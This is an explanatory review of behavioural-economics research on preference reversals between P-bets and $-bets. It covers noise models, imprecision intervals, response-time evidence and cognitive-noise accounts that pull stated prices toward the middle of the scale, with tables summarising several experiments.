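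Suppose a woman values bets at their expected value, and let φ(z) = z. She chooses each of these two bets half the time, and her median price for each is $4.47. Her prices can go as high as $4.75 for the P-bet and $23.50 for the $-bet, and her average prices are $4.12 and $6.44. This skewed noise makes her overprice the $-bet on average, even though her utility is unbiased. But it has much less effect on the order of her prices. She prices the $-bet above the P-bet only about 53% of the time, so standard reversals barely outnumber non-standard ones.

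Collins and James tested the model on 60 people, each of whom made 90 decisions, with one drawn for payment. They estimated two numbers for each person, a risk attitude and a degree of randomness. They asked for ordinary selling prices under the BDM mechanism and also for probability equivalents. In one version of the probability task, a person owned some cash and stated the winning probability at which she would swap it for a bet. In another, she owned a bet and stated what chance of winning $80 she would find equally good.

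| Response mode compared with choices | Standard, observed | Standard, predicted | Non-standard, observed | Non-standard, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling price of a bet | 45.0% | 20.6% | 2.7% | 20.3% |
| Probability that would match some cash | 17.0% | 22.9% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Chance of $80 that would match a bet | 15.7% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 16.5% |

The second row is harder to interpret because each pair of bets in that task allowed only one kind of reversal, but the overall result is still clear. Blavatskyy's model comes close to fitting the data when people answer in probabilities and fits badly when they answer in money. Collins and James concluded that both randomness and the response mode cause reversals.

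Their estimates for individuals are harder to reconcile with a latent utility. When they estimated each person's risk attitude separately from prices, probability equivalents and choices, the three estimates were essentially unrelated (correlations between −0.16 and −0.03). If one utility governs every answer, someone who is cautious in one task should be cautious in the others. Individual estimates are imprecise, which lowers correlations, but estimates of each person's randomness came from the same answers and did correlate across tasks (0.35 to 0.64).

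Probability answers produced fewer reversals than price answers, even though people handled them less well. The tasks included simple checks, such as stating a value for a guaranteed $12. Ignoring errors of a cent or a percentage point, 30% of people failed both checks when they answered with probabilities, compared with 17% when they answered with prices. Probability answers may have agreed with choices more often because people make similar mistakes when giving probabilities and when choosing.

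### Overpricing and the time people take to choose

If noise alone cannot explain the prices, one remedy is to add a bias. Alós-Ferrer, Granic and Wagner (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, assume that people always choose the bet with the higher utility. Their prices are

price of the P-bet = u(P) + noise

price of the $-bet = u($) + K + noise,

where K is a positive amount of overpricing. The utilities are fixed for any given decision, and only prices are random. Noise produces reversals of both kinds, and K makes the standard kind more common.

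So far, this only builds the known result into the model. To get a new prediction to test, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assumed that people take longer to choose when two utilities are close. Noise is more likely to put two prices in the wrong order when the utilities are close, so choices that end in a reversal should be slower than choices of the same bet that don't.

When people's prices agree with their choices, choosing the $-bet should take longer than choosing the P-bet. K raises the price of the $-bet, so someone who slightly prefers the $-bet will usually price it higher too, but someone who slightly prefers the P-bet will often still price the $-bet higher. The consistent choices of $-bets therefore include more cases where people value the two bets almost equally, and these choices should take longer.

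In the first experiment, 141 students priced 40 bets, chose between the bets in 20 pairs and then priced the bets again. For 67 students, the BDM mechanism determined payment in the pricing tasks. The other 74 played whichever of two randomly drawn bets they had priced higher, so only the order of their prices mattered. Choices that led to standard reversals were slower in both groups. Choices that led to non-standard reversals were slower in the second group, but not reliably slower in the BDM group. Consistent choices of $-bets took roughly 13% to 17% longer than consistent choices of P-bets in both groups, in line with the less obvious prediction.

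A second experiment, with 215 people, was designed to remove K. Some participants ranked six bets at a time by how much they wanted to play them, others ranked them by the lowest price they would accept, and a third group stated prices as before. In both ranking groups, standard reversals were much rarer, and people who chose the $-bet now reversed more often than people who chose the P-bet. The model predicts equal rates when K is zero. But about two-thirds of choices favoured the P-bet, so a few mistaken choices could explain some of the difference, as in the example with 41% and 44%. Choices that led to reversals were still slower, which supports the claim that noise causes reversals even without overpricing.

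These response times are good evidence that people reverse more often when they find a choice hard, but weaker evidence for a shared utility. A construction theorist could say that the values people built while choosing were close together, and that they then priced the options using different values. The model also doesn't explain where K comes from.

One result does not fit the model. The median choice took 13.4 seconds in the group that stated prices and 9.6 seconds in the group that ranked bets without thinking about prices, although both groups chose from the same pairs on the same screens. If choice times depend only on the difference in utility, as the model assumes, an earlier task should not affect them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that thinking about prices creates a conflict between different ways of deciding. Asking people for prices may therefore change how they make choices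 afterwards.

### Measuring the same people many times

The most direct way to deal with noise is to ask each question repeatedly and see whether the reversals remain. Loomes and Pogrebna did this for choices and stated values in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017).

They first warned that single answers can mislead. Imagine 100 people who value two bets at the same sum and are equally likely to choose either, but whose choices vary more when the $-bet is involved. When offered a somewhat larger sum, they choose the money over the P-bet 93% of the time, but choose the $-bet over the money 27% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 12 or 13 people who choose the $-bet over the money, the money over the P-bet, and the P-bet over the $-bet, and only two or three who show the opposite cycle. The difference would count as systematic on a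 standard statistical test, although everyone's underlying preferences are transitive.

Loomes and Pogrebna therefore estimated the sum at which each person would choose the bet half the time. In their first experiment, 101 people chose between a 30% chance of £40 and each of nine sure amounts, and did the same for a 70% chance of £15. They faced each of these choices four times, and also chose directly between the two bets eight times. Only ten people had estimated values that contradicted their majority choice between the bets. Nine of them did so in the standard direction, and none of the nine by more than £1.50.

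The second experiment added stated values. The 184 participants considered a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They again chose between the bets eight times and between each bet and various sure amounts four times. They also stated a value for each bet four times, mixed in among the choices, with the BDM mechanism determining payment. To make this task as much like choosing as they could, Loomes and Pogrebna avoided any mention of buying, selling or prices and had participants move a slider that always started at zero. They used the median of each person's stated values for each bet.

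| | Value from repeated choices | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet, average | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| P-bet, average | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People who valued the $-bet more | 46 | 156 |
| Standard reversals | 12 | 117 |
| Non-standard reversals | 1 | 1 |

Of the 117 people who showed the standard reversal, 102 chose the P-bet all eight times. 85 people chose the P-bet every time but valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay. Blavatskyy's model allows some reversals this extreme, but not for these bets.

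Noise around a single utility cannot account for these reversals. If the noise were symmetric, using medians and majority choices should have removed most of them, as it nearly did within choices. A person's four stated values for the $-bet had an average standard deviation of £4.32, but stated values exceeded the values inferred from choices by an average of £11.77. The two-error model also cannot produce the observed pattern, in which most people chose the P-bet but 85% put a higher value on the $-bet.

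The choices were largely consistent with one another, unlike those in Li and Loomes's later experiment with delayed payments. The stated values were also consistent: people who stated a high value for one $-bet tended to do so for another (a rank correlation of 0.92), and the correlation between the two similar P-bets was 0.85. But people's stated values were only weakly correlated with the values implied by their own choices (0.17 for the $-bet and 0.31 for the P-bet).

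This is a problem for models in which people find a price by making a series of choices in their heads. In one such model, decision field theory, a person starts from some amount, asks herself whether she would rather have it or the bet, and adjusts it until she has no preference. Starting too high would explain why she overvalues the $-bet. But if the model is right, people who demand the most money before giving up the bet in real choices should also state the highest values, and that tendency was weak.

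Loomes and Pogrebna also looked at how much more each person valued the $-bet than the P-bet. When people stated values, this difference correlated strongly across two pairs of bets (0.89), but it was almost uncorrelated with the difference implied by their choices (0.005). Because the values inferred from choices are estimates, their error must lower the second correlation somewhat, but it seems unlikely to reduce it to near zero.

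A defender of latent utility can still appeal to a response-mode bias, but the bias has to differ greatly between people, stay steady for each person, and be almost unrelated to what that person chooses. Adding the same amount to everyone's price for the $-bet would not be enough, because it would leave people in the same order by price. A bias that meets all three conditions is hard to distinguish from a second set of values.

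## Preferences that are ranges rather than points

People may value a bet only to within a range, whereas the models of random error all give it one exact value, however badly people report it. Someone who owns a 25% chance of $80 would refuse $2 for it and accept $40 without hesitation, but she may not know whether she would sell it for $15. The sums she is unsure about make up her imprecision interval. If she has to name a single price, the response mode may affect which point in the interval she picks.

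Being unsure in this sense is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between the bet and $15, she would take $16 over the bet. If she is unsure whether she prefers the bet to $15, she will probably be just as unsure about $16, even though she knows she would rather have $16 than $15.

### MacCrimmon and Smith's proposal

In an unpublished 1986 paper, MacCrimmon and Smith suggested that this kind of imprecision causes preference reversals. Butler and Loomes describe the model in *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*. In this model, people rule out some answers because they notice when one option is better than another in every respect, and others because they feel sure those answers are wrong. The remaining answers form an interval, and people may name any point inside it on a given occasion.

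A P-bet might offer a 70% chance of 24 Australian dollars, and a $-bet a 25% chance of A$80. A sensible price is no higher than the prize, so prices can go up to A$24 for the P-bet and A$80 for the $-bet. People could instead state what chance of winning A$160 would be as good as each bet. A 25% chance of A$160 is clearly better than a 25% chance of A$80, so the answer for the $-bet has to be below 25%. By the same reasoning, the answer for the P-bet only has to be below 70%.

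| | Possible prices | Price equal to expected value | Possible chances of A$160 | Chance with the same expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | A$0 to A$24 | A$16.80 | 0% to 70% | 10.5% |
| $-bet | A$0 to A$80 | A$20.00 | 0% to 25% | 12.5% |

A price can exceed expected value by up to A$60 for the $-bet but only A$7.20 for the P-bet. When people answer in probabilities instead, the P-bet has far more room above its expected value. If people's answers drift upward into the available room, they will overvalue the $-bet when they answer in money and the P-bet when they answer in probabilities. The model therefore predicts standard reversals with certainty equivalents and non-standard reversals with probability equivalents.

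Besides room, the prediction requires the interval, or the points people pick from it, to lie toward the roomier side. Otherwise, a person could have a very wide interval centred on the bet's expected value, and her answers would be too low as often as too high.

### Testing both predictions

Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tested the model with these two bets. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, describe how Butler and Loomes measured the intervals. Participants compared a bet with a series of sure amounts. Each time they chose one of four answers: they definitely preferred the bet, thought they preferred the bet but were not sure, thought they preferred the money but were not sure, or definitely preferred the money. A person's certainty equivalent was the amount at which she began to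 lean toward the money, and her interval was the range of amounts for which she gave a "not sure" answer. A second task replaced the sure amounts with chances of winning A$160.

The $-bet had the wider interval in money, and the P-bet had the wider one in probability. According to Cubitt and colleagues, the intervals in this study and its sequel covered 21% to 28% of the possible answers. For these bets, the money intervals would be roughly A$17 to A$22 wide for the $-bet and A$5 to A$7 wide for the P-bet. The probability intervals, measured in chances of winning A$160, would be about 5 to 7 percentage points wide for the $-bet and 15 to 20 for the P-bet.

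Both predicted kinds of reversal appeared. Standard reversals outnumbered non-standard ones with certainty equivalents, as in earlier experiments. Non-standard reversals were more common with probability equivalents, a pattern that apparently no one had reported before.

The second pattern is a problem for any theory based only on people overpricing $-bets, but imprecision is not the only possible cause. Scale compatibility also predicts the pattern, because people who answer in probabilities should give more weight to the chance of winning, which favours the P-bet. A Bayesian account in which people pull uncertain answers toward the middle of the scale predicts it too.

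Non-standard reversals may also be less dominant than the 2007 result suggests. Collins and James objected that no earlier study had obtained probability equivalents by a procedure comparable to the original selling task. In their own experiment, participants stated what chance of winning $80 would match a bet, and the usual asymmetry disappeared but did not reverse.

### Evidence from choices

Butler and Loomes paid people according to their choices but could not reward them for reporting an interval accurately, so a sceptic might doubt that the intervals mean anything. In *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) looked for the same pattern in choices alone. If people are less sure what the $-bet is worth in money, they should switch from the bet to the money more gradually as the sum increases.

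In the 2007 experiment, as the sure amount rose, the share of people choosing the $-bet over it fell more slowly than the share choosing the P-bet. When the alternative was instead a rising chance of A$160, the share choosing the P-bet fell more slowly.

The new experiment repeated these comparisons with 138 students, using a $-bet that offered a 25% chance of £40 and a P-bet that offered either a 90% or a 65% chance of £10. Each student compared both bets with the same four sure sums and the same four chances of winning £60, and made every choice at least three times. Choices again seemed noisier for the $-bet than for the P-bet when the alternative was a sure sum, but noisier for the P-bet when the alternative was a chance of £60.

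This rules out a common model of noise, in which each bet has its own fixed amount of random error whatever the alternative is, but it doesn't rule out noise in general. Butler and colleagues showed that Blavatskyy's model can produce the pattern, and so can a model in which a person's attitude to risk varies between decisions.

### Two overlapping intervals

A small example shows how an unsettled attitude to risk could produce both kinds of interval. Suppose a woman values a prize of x dollars at xᵃ, and any value of a between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable to her. At a = 1, she values a bet at its expected value, and at lower values she is more cautious. A chance p of winning x is then worth a sure amount of

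x·p^(1/a),

and it is as good as a chance of winning A$160 equal to

p(x/160)ᵃ.

Applied to the two bets from 2007, these formulas give the following intervals.

| | Sure amount as good as the bet | Chance of A$160 as good as the bet |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet | A$11.76 to A$16.80 | 10.5% to 27.1% |
| $-bet | A$5.00 to A$20.00 | 12.5% to 17.7% |

Her intervals for the two bets overlap on both scales, but the $-bet has the wider interval in money and the P-bet has the wider one in probability. Suppose she tends to answer near the top of her intervals, as a seller might. She then values the $-bet more highly in money, at about A$20 compared with A$16.80 for the P-bet, but values the P-bet more highly in probability, at about 27% compared with 18% for the $-bet.

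If she chooses between the bets directly, she will take the P-bet whenever a is below about 0.86. A cautious choice followed by high prices gives a standard reversal, while a bolder choice followed by high probabilities gives a non-standard one. If she answered near the bottom of her intervals instead, she would price the P-bet at A$11.76 and the other bet at A$5. This may partly explain why standard reversals were less common when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices in 1971.

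Imprecision could also come from people's vague understanding of numerical probabilities, which Bayrak and Hey (2017) model in *Expected utility theory with imprecise probability perception*. In their model, also known as preference cloud theory, a person who reads "25%" has a range of chances in mind, so the bet has a range of expected utilities, and she settles on a value between the highest and the lowest. If she thinks of 25% as anything from 20% to 30%, the expected value of the $-bet runs from A$16 to A$24. If she is equally vague about 70%, the expected value of the P-bet runs only from A$15.60 to A$18.

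That explains the wide interval for the $-bet in money. But equal vagueness about both chances would also make the $-bet's interval wider when people answer in chances of winning A$160, and Butler and Loomes found the opposite. For the theory to fit this result, people would have to be much vaguer about 70% than about 25%. The response mode would also have to affect where in the range they settle, because someone who always settled at the same relative point would have one value for each bet and would not reverse.

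### Whether intervals measure anything

Cubitt and colleagues tested whether imprecision intervals vary sensibly, whether they last, and whether they help explain what people do. Participants received a table for each bet, listing sums of money from the bet's lowest prize to its highest in steps of 50 pence. For each sum, they marked whether they were sure they preferred the bet, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. They also marked the point at which they would switch from the bet to the money. At the end, each person received what they had chosen in one randomly drawn row. The analysis covered 79 people and 33 bets.

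On average, 87% of people used the "not sure" column for any given bet, and so reported an interval. Some people were never unsure, while others had intervals averaging over £9.

The intervals were wider when the prizes were further apart. For a 40% chance of £18 and a 60% chance of £14, the average width was £1.00. When Cubitt and colleagues changed the prizes to £30 and £6, keeping the expected value the same, the average width grew to £6.55. In every bet in this series, the average interval covered 25% to 27% of the difference between the prizes. Lowering all the prizes by the same amount changed the width little.

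The steady proportion could be a product of the tables. Bets with widely separated prizes had longer tables, so a person who marked off a quarter of each table would produce the same result. But in other series the table stayed the same length while the chances changed, and the intervals still varied, from about 15% of the range for bets that were nearly certain to pay one particular amount to about 25% for bets that were far from certain. People were evidently responding to the bets as well as to the layout.

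The intervals were also stable. Participants answered some tables twice, with at least 15 minutes of other tasks in between, and the average width changed by only about 0.5%. Practice in naming a switching point did not make people surer of their preferences.

Wider intervals went with less consistent valuations. Across the 14 repeated bets, average width accounted for 82% of the differences in how much people's certainty equivalents varied. The link was weaker for individual answers. After controlling for features of the bets, a person's two valuations differed by about 11 pence more for each extra pound of interval width.

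Imprecision was much less successful at explaining violations of expected utility theory. In their later paper, Butler and Loomes had argued that it could explain several of them, using the same reasoning about available room. Most of the possible equivalents to an 80% chance of A$40 look cautious, while most of the possible equivalents to a 20% chance look risk-seeking. People who pick from an imprecise range may therefore seem to change their attitude to risk.

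In valuations collected by Cubitt and colleagues, 79% of people ranked a sure £22.50 above an 80% chance of £30, but only 31% ranked a 25% chance of £22.50 above a 20% chance of £30. This violates expected utility theory, because the second pair differs from the first only in that both chances are divided by four. If imprecision were the cause, people with wider intervals should have switched more often. Cubitt and colleagues found a clear association in only one of four such comparisons. They found none for a second well-known violation, and for a third the only clear association was in the opposite direction, with fewer violations among people with wider intervals.

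These tests involved only about 40 people each, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also bear only indirectly on preference reversals, because participants never chose between two bets. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that imprecision is the shared cause of many anomalies.

The results for two low-probability bets bear more closely on the overpricing of $-bets. For a 20% chance of £30, which has an expected value of £6, the average interval was centred on £9.05 and the average certainty equivalent was £8.06. For a 4% chance of £30, which has an expected value of £1.20, the figures were £5.97 and £4.78. People overvalued both bets even though they switched below the middle of their intervals, so the overvaluation was already in the range they considered reasonable and did not come from picking a high point within it. Selling prices might encourage people to pick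 higher points, but this experiment does not support that part of the explanation.

### What an interval is

An imprecision interval could represent uncertainty about a precise value. On this view, a person has a latent utility for the bet but cannot read it exactly, just as someone guessing the weight of a suitcase may be sure only that it is between 15 and 20 kilos. When she names a price, random variation or a response-mode bias determines which point in the interval she gives, so the interval describes measurement error.

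This would give defenders of latent utility a limit on the bias, which they badly need. If people never state a price they are sure is wrong, the bias cannot be larger than the interval. For the 25% chance of £50 in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, an interval covering 21% to 28% of the possible prices would be £10.50 to £14 wide. The average gap of £11.77 between stated values and choices just about fits, but only if people chose as though the bet were worth the least they considered reasonable and priced it as though it were worth the most. This comparison is rough because Loomes and Pogrebna did not measure intervals. They concluded that choosing and valuing seem to evoke very different cognitive processes.

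The person's preferences may instead be incomplete, so that she has no precise value to discover. We can represent such preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. In the earlier example, the set contains a function for every value of a from 0.5 to 1. All of them rank the $-bet above A$4 and below A$21, but they disagree about A$12, so she has no preference between the bet and A$12 until something makes her form one.

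She constructs her preferences within limits, since the response mode can influence which function she uses but not whether she prefers more money to less. The context might also influence which function she uses. Butler and Loomes cite a ranking experiment by Bateman and colleagues in which the money values implied for two bets were about 50% higher when most of the other bets in the set were less attractive.

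The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of incomplete preferences in *Hard Choices* (1986), in which people can face a decision without having resolved a conflict between their values. An option is permissible if it is best under at least one way of valuing that they have not ruled out. If several options pass this test, people can choose among them using a secondary consideration, such as which has the least bad worst outcome. Someone who finds both bets permissible may choose one and price the other higher without misreading a settled preference.

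In *Levi's Account of Preference Reversals* (2002), Erik Angner agreed that a person who follows Levi's theory can reverse, but argued that Levi's particular account of the experiments conflicts with the evidence. More generally, a set of utility functions permits reversals in both directions, so it predicts the standard kind only with an extra rule about which function people use when they choose and which when they price. Comparing worst outcomes would favour the P-bet in Lichtenstein and Slovic's pair in which the P-bet could lose $1 and the $-bet $2. But it cannot distinguish between bets that both pay nothing when they lose, and people reverse on those as well.

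The measuring procedure might also create the interval. Some people may tick "not sure" because the option is there, even though they could have given a definite answer. This cannot fully explain the intervals, because they vary regularly with the bets and closely track the variability of valuations. But the procedure surely affects their width, and a bet whose interval is wide in money can have a narrow one in probability. Cubitt and colleagues therefore treat an interval as a fact about a bet on a particular scale. The example with a shows that one range of attitudes can look different on two scales, so the difference does not make the intervals meaningless.

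Reported intervals cannot show whether people are uncertain about a precise value or have no precise value. Cubitt and colleagues compare an unsure participant with someone who is unsure whether François Hollande is president of France. The question about Hollande has an answer even if the person does not know it, but there may be no answer to whether a bet is worth exactly A$12 to the participant. She would tick the same box whether or not there is one. If she stays unsure when the offer rises from A$12 to A$13, her preferences may be incomplete, or she may have an exact value but know only that it lies between A$5 and A$20.

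The stability of the intervals does not settle the question either. If people had a precise value, they might come to know it better with experience, and their intervals would shrink. The intervals in Cubitt and colleagues' experiment did not shrink, but participants did not play any of the bets between giving their first and second answers, so they had learned little that could have made them surer.

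## Stated prices pulled toward the middle of the scale

If imprecision causes reversals, people must tend to pick answers toward the side of the scale with more room, and MacCrimmon and Smith's model does not explain why they would. They may do so because moving toward the middle is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. A teacher who judges a new pupil from one short quiz should guess that the pupil's ability is closer to the class average than the quiz score suggests. The less reliable the quiz, the closer to the average the guess should be. People may treat their impressions of a bet's worth in the same way.

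Suppose a person's impression of an option is its true value v plus random noise that averages to zero. Before considering the option, she expects values to be spread around a centre c. If the noise and the spread both follow a normal distribution, her best estimate will on average be

(1 − k)v + kc,

where k is the variance of the noise divided by the sum of the two variances. She is off by k(c − v) on average, although the noise favoured neither direction. A stable utility with unbiased noise can therefore produce biased answers. The formula also puts a limit on the bias, because her average estimate can move toward the centre but not past it.

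*Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews models built on this idea. In many of them, called noisy coding models, people have only an imprecise sense of the amounts and probabilities they read. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the evidence. Enke and Graeber measured cognitive uncertainty, how unsure people say they are about their own answers, and used it to predict how weakly people's valuations respond to probabilities. Oprea found the same weak response in problems that were just as complicated but had no risk.

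However, noisy coding has trouble explaining preference reversals. If people misperceive a 19% chance in the same way whatever the question, it should make no difference whether they are choosing or pricing. Shubatt and Yang therefore put the noise in the comparison between two options, so the noise depends on what people compare a bet with.

### A simplified example

The woman from the first section might truly value the $23.50 bet at $4.00 and the $4.75 bet at $4.30. She will usually choose the $4.75 bet. When she prices each bet, she considers sums from zero up to its prize, and her answer moves toward the middle of that range. The percentages below are invented for illustration and do not come from Shubatt and Yang's model.

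| | True value | Middle of the range | Pull toward the middle | Stated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% chance of $23.50 | $4.00 | $11.75 | 25% | $5.94 |
| 94% chance of $4.75 | $4.30 | $2.38 | 5% | $4.20 |

Her prices reverse her true order. The range matters as much as the strength of the pull. Even if both prices were pulled only 5% toward the middle of their ranges, she would still price the $-bet higher, at $4.39, because the middle of its range is so far above its value.

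### What makes a comparison hard

In Shubatt and Yang's model, a person who compares options x and y receives the signal

s = sgn(vₓ − vᵧ) + ε/√τ,

where sgn is +1 if x is better and −1 if y is better, ε is standard normal noise, and τ is the ease of the comparison. She has no prior reason to favour either option, so she picks x when the signal is positive. She picks the better option with probability Φ(√τ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. That is 50% when τ is zero and 84% when τ is one. Her choices are noisy, but she is never more likely to pick the worse option.

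The ease of comparing two bets depends on a ratio:

τ = H( |EU(x) − EU(y)| / d(x, y) ),

where EU is expected utility and H is an increasing function that is zero at zero. To find d, line up the outcomes of each bet from best to worst and average the gaps in utility between them, ignoring which bet is ahead. The ratio is 1 if one bet is at least as good at every point. It is close to 0 if large advantages nearly cancel large disadvantages.

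Suppose instead that the woman values bets at their expected value and compares each with a sure $3. The $-bet gives her a 19% chance of getting $20.50 more, an advantage worth $3.90 on average, and an 81% chance of getting $3 less, a disadvantage worth $2.43. The difference is $1.47 and the sum is $6.33, so the ratio of the difference to the sum is 0.23. The P-bet's advantage is worth $1.65 and its disadvantage $0.18, so the difference is again $1.47, but the ratio is 0.80. With the noise settings in Shubatt and Yang's simulations, she would choose the $-bet over $3 about 56% of the time and the P-bet over $3 about 78% of the time, although both bets are better than $3 by the same amount.

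### From comparisons to prices

Shubatt and Yang model pricing as a price list. The person knows the order of the n prices on the list, but receives only a noisy signal about how the bet compares with each one. From all the signals together, she works out where the bet probably belongs and switches from the prices to the bet at that point. There are n + 1 places where it could belong. Let R be the place she picks, counting from the top, and suppose the bet is equally easy to compare with every price. Shubatt and Yang prove that

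- as τ approaches zero, the average of R approaches (n + 2)/2, the middle of the list;
- as τ grows without limit, R converges to the bet's true place.

Someone who learns nothing from the comparisons has no reason to think one position on the list is more likely than another, so she puts the bet in the middle. If the list has 15 prices in equal steps from $23.50 to zero, her average price is $11.75.

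This result depends on how the prices are spread across the rows of the list. If most of the rows were below $5, the same ignorance would lead her to price the $-bet below $5. In the original experiments, people named a price without seeing a list. Applying the model to them requires assuming that they imagined a range of prices, and the model does not specify which range.

### Answering in probabilities

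The distortion should move to the P-bet if people state what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet. The $-bet closely resembles a small chance of $24, so it becomes the easier bet to compare. The table gives the ratio for four comparisons, again for someone who values bets at their expected value. The bet is better by $1.47 in all four.

| | Compared with a sure $3 | Compared with a 12.5% chance of $24 |
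|---|---|---|
| $-bet | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| P-bet | 0.80 | 0.23 |

Each bet is worth the same as an 18.6% chance of $24. The possible answers run from zero to 19% for the $-bet and from zero to 94% for the P-bet. Swapping the two pulls in the simplified example would move the $-bet 5% of the way toward its midpoint of 9.5%, to about 18%, and the P-bet 25% of the way toward its midpoint of 47%, to about 26%.

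The model therefore makes a prediction that some rival theories do not. In regret theory, people choose partly by anticipating how they would feel about the option they turned down, which can make their choices circular. Shubatt and Yang point out that the assumptions that let regret theory explain the standard reversal also imply that the reversal should survive when people answer in probabilities. Their own model is fairly inflexible about the direction of reversals. They simulated it for attitudes to risk from extreme caution to extreme boldness and for many levels of noise, and it never produced a case in which choices favoured the $-bet while average money valuations favoured the P-bet.

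### The experiments

Shubatt and Yang tested the prediction on 151 people, using three P-bets and three $-bets much like those in the example, and versions with prizes 1.6 times as large. Everyone chose between pairs of bets. Some people also valued each bet in money on a price list, and the others gave the chance of winning $24 (or 1.6 times as much for the larger bets) that they considered just as good as the bet. Another 152 people did the same with delayed payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. They stated either an immediate cash value or the delay at which $27.50 would be just as good, so a shorter delay meant a higher valuation. One in five people in the first experiment and one in ten in the second could be paid for one of their decisions.

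Choices clearly favoured the P-bets and the sooner payments. The median valuations for the nine pairings in each experiment were as follows.

| | Valued in money | Valued in the other unit |
|---|---|---|
| Bets | $-bet higher in all 9 pairings, by $0.88 to $1.50 | P-bet higher in all 9, by 27 to 32 percentage points |
| Delayed payments | Later payment higher in 7 of 9, by up to $1.88 | Sooner payment higher in all 9, by about 440 to 575 days |

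The differences in money were statistically significant in six pairings of bets and five pairings of delayed payments. All the differences in the other units were significant.

Shubatt and Yang regard the medians as evidence against Blavatskyy's model, in which a person's median prices must rank the bets in the same order as her usual choices. But the model's prediction is about one person's repeated answers, and these medians are taken across people who may have had different preferences. Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment is stronger evidence because they calculated a median for each person.

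People's reported uncertainty mostly changed as the model predicts. They were 56% more uncertain about $-bets than P-bets when answering in money, and 16% less uncertain when answering in probabilities. With delayed payments, they were 32% less uncertain about the later ones when answering in delays. They were 10% more uncertain about the later ones when answering in cash values, but that difference could have been chance. In both experiments, among people who answered in money, those with above-median uncertainty reversed their preferences about 16 percentage points more often, although the result for bets was not quite statistically significant.

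This pattern could arise without a latent utility. The money lists started at each option's own prize, and the probability lists at each bet's own chance of winning. Someone who ticked rows at random would, on average, have valued the $23.50 bet at about $11.75 and the $4.75 bet at about $2.38, but would have valued the P-bet far more highly when answering in probabilities. A person who had not valued the bet until asked might also feel unsure and settle near the middle of the list. Scale compatibility also predicts the change of direction.

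The results of a further experiment with 302 people are harder to explain by scale compatibility. Some participants stated certainty equivalents for bets with chances from 3% to 97%. They overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones, a pattern that prospect theory, the leading psychological theory of risky choice, attributes to the way people weigh probabilities. Others were offered sure sums and stated what chance of a larger prize would be as good as each sum. Their answers were more cautious than the certainty equivalents when the sum was small relative to the prize, and bolder when it was large. If people gave more weight to whatever unit they answered in, the answers in probabilities should have been more cautious throughout. A pull toward the middle of the scale explains why they were more cautious only for small sums.

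The experiment also included delayed payments. When people stated cash values, they discounted short delays steeply and long ones much less, but the pattern reversed when they stated delays instead.

### The same choices with and without a list

If the list itself causes the distortion, people should answer differently when they see its rows one at a time. Freeman and Mayraz (2018), in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, found that people took more risks when they saw a choice between a safe prize and a risky one in a list than when they saw it alone. A pull toward the middle would have this effect only if the middle row was worth more than the bet, so it may not fully explain the result.

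Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider (2023), in *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking*, questioned whether prospect theory applies to much beyond certainty equivalents. They took the lists used to measure certainty equivalents and also presented each choice separately. According to Shubatt and Yang, *Cognitive Frictions and Canonical Patterns in Risk-Taking* (Bouchouicha, Oprea, Vieider and Wu, 2026) uses cognitive noise to explain why the "fourfold pattern" tends to disappear when people make separate choices. In this pattern, people gamble on unlikely gains but play safe with likely ones, and do the opposite with losses. Both the 2026 model and Shubatt and Yang's let the amount of noise depend on the task, but Shubatt and Yang's also covers the difference between answers in money and answers in probabilities.

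Imai and colleagues found similar differences when they combined 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. On a scale where 1 means that people respond to probabilities in full proportion, the average was 0.68. The response was weaker in studies that used price lists than in studies that used separate choices. It was stronger when the probabilities varied down the list instead of the sums of money, and in a fair share of those studies people responded too strongly.

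How researchers asked the question predicted these estimates better than any other feature of the studies, which suggests that procedure invariance fails well beyond preference reversals. But Imai and colleagues could explain only about a fifth of the variation in responsiveness between studies, and response modes accounted for 36% of that explained part, or roughly 8% of the total. They also warn that studies using different methods may differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't show that the method caused the difference.

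### Prices the pull cannot reach

A pull toward the middle cannot explain everything in the earlier experiments. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, people's choices implied a value of £6.55 for the $-bet, but their average stated value was £18.32. To explain that gap, the pull would have to move the value 64% of the way from £6.55 to £25, which is a large but possible shift. For the P-bet, choices implied a value of £8.18. A pull toward £6 should have made the stated value lower than that, but it was slightly higher.

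Li and Loomes's results are harder to explain by a pull toward the middle of the scale. Their participants' average stated value for £2,500 in five years was £1,500, but a pull toward the middle of the range from zero to £2,500 could not raise it above £1,250. Also, if noise leaves separate choices unbiased, direct choices should not conflict with choices against cash. Shubatt and Yang could reply that people who see many cash amounts in succession may start to treat them as a list. If they don't, either something besides the pull raised the stated values or the choices understated what the payments were worth.

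### Whether choices reveal the true value

Shubatt and Yang infer the true values of bets and delayed payments from choices, which is a problem if choices can understate values. Choices are unbiased in their model because they assume that people begin with no reason to favour either option. Someone who had learned from experience that long shots usually disappoint would lean toward the P-bet whenever the comparison was hard. Her choices would then be biased, and her prices might be closer to her true values.

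Some evidence suggests that choices are biased. *Noise and Bias*, a study of probability judgements and people's attraction to sure outcomes, models people as sometimes comparing values imprecisely and sometimes using a simple shortcut. It reports two experiments in which neither process alone could explain the results.

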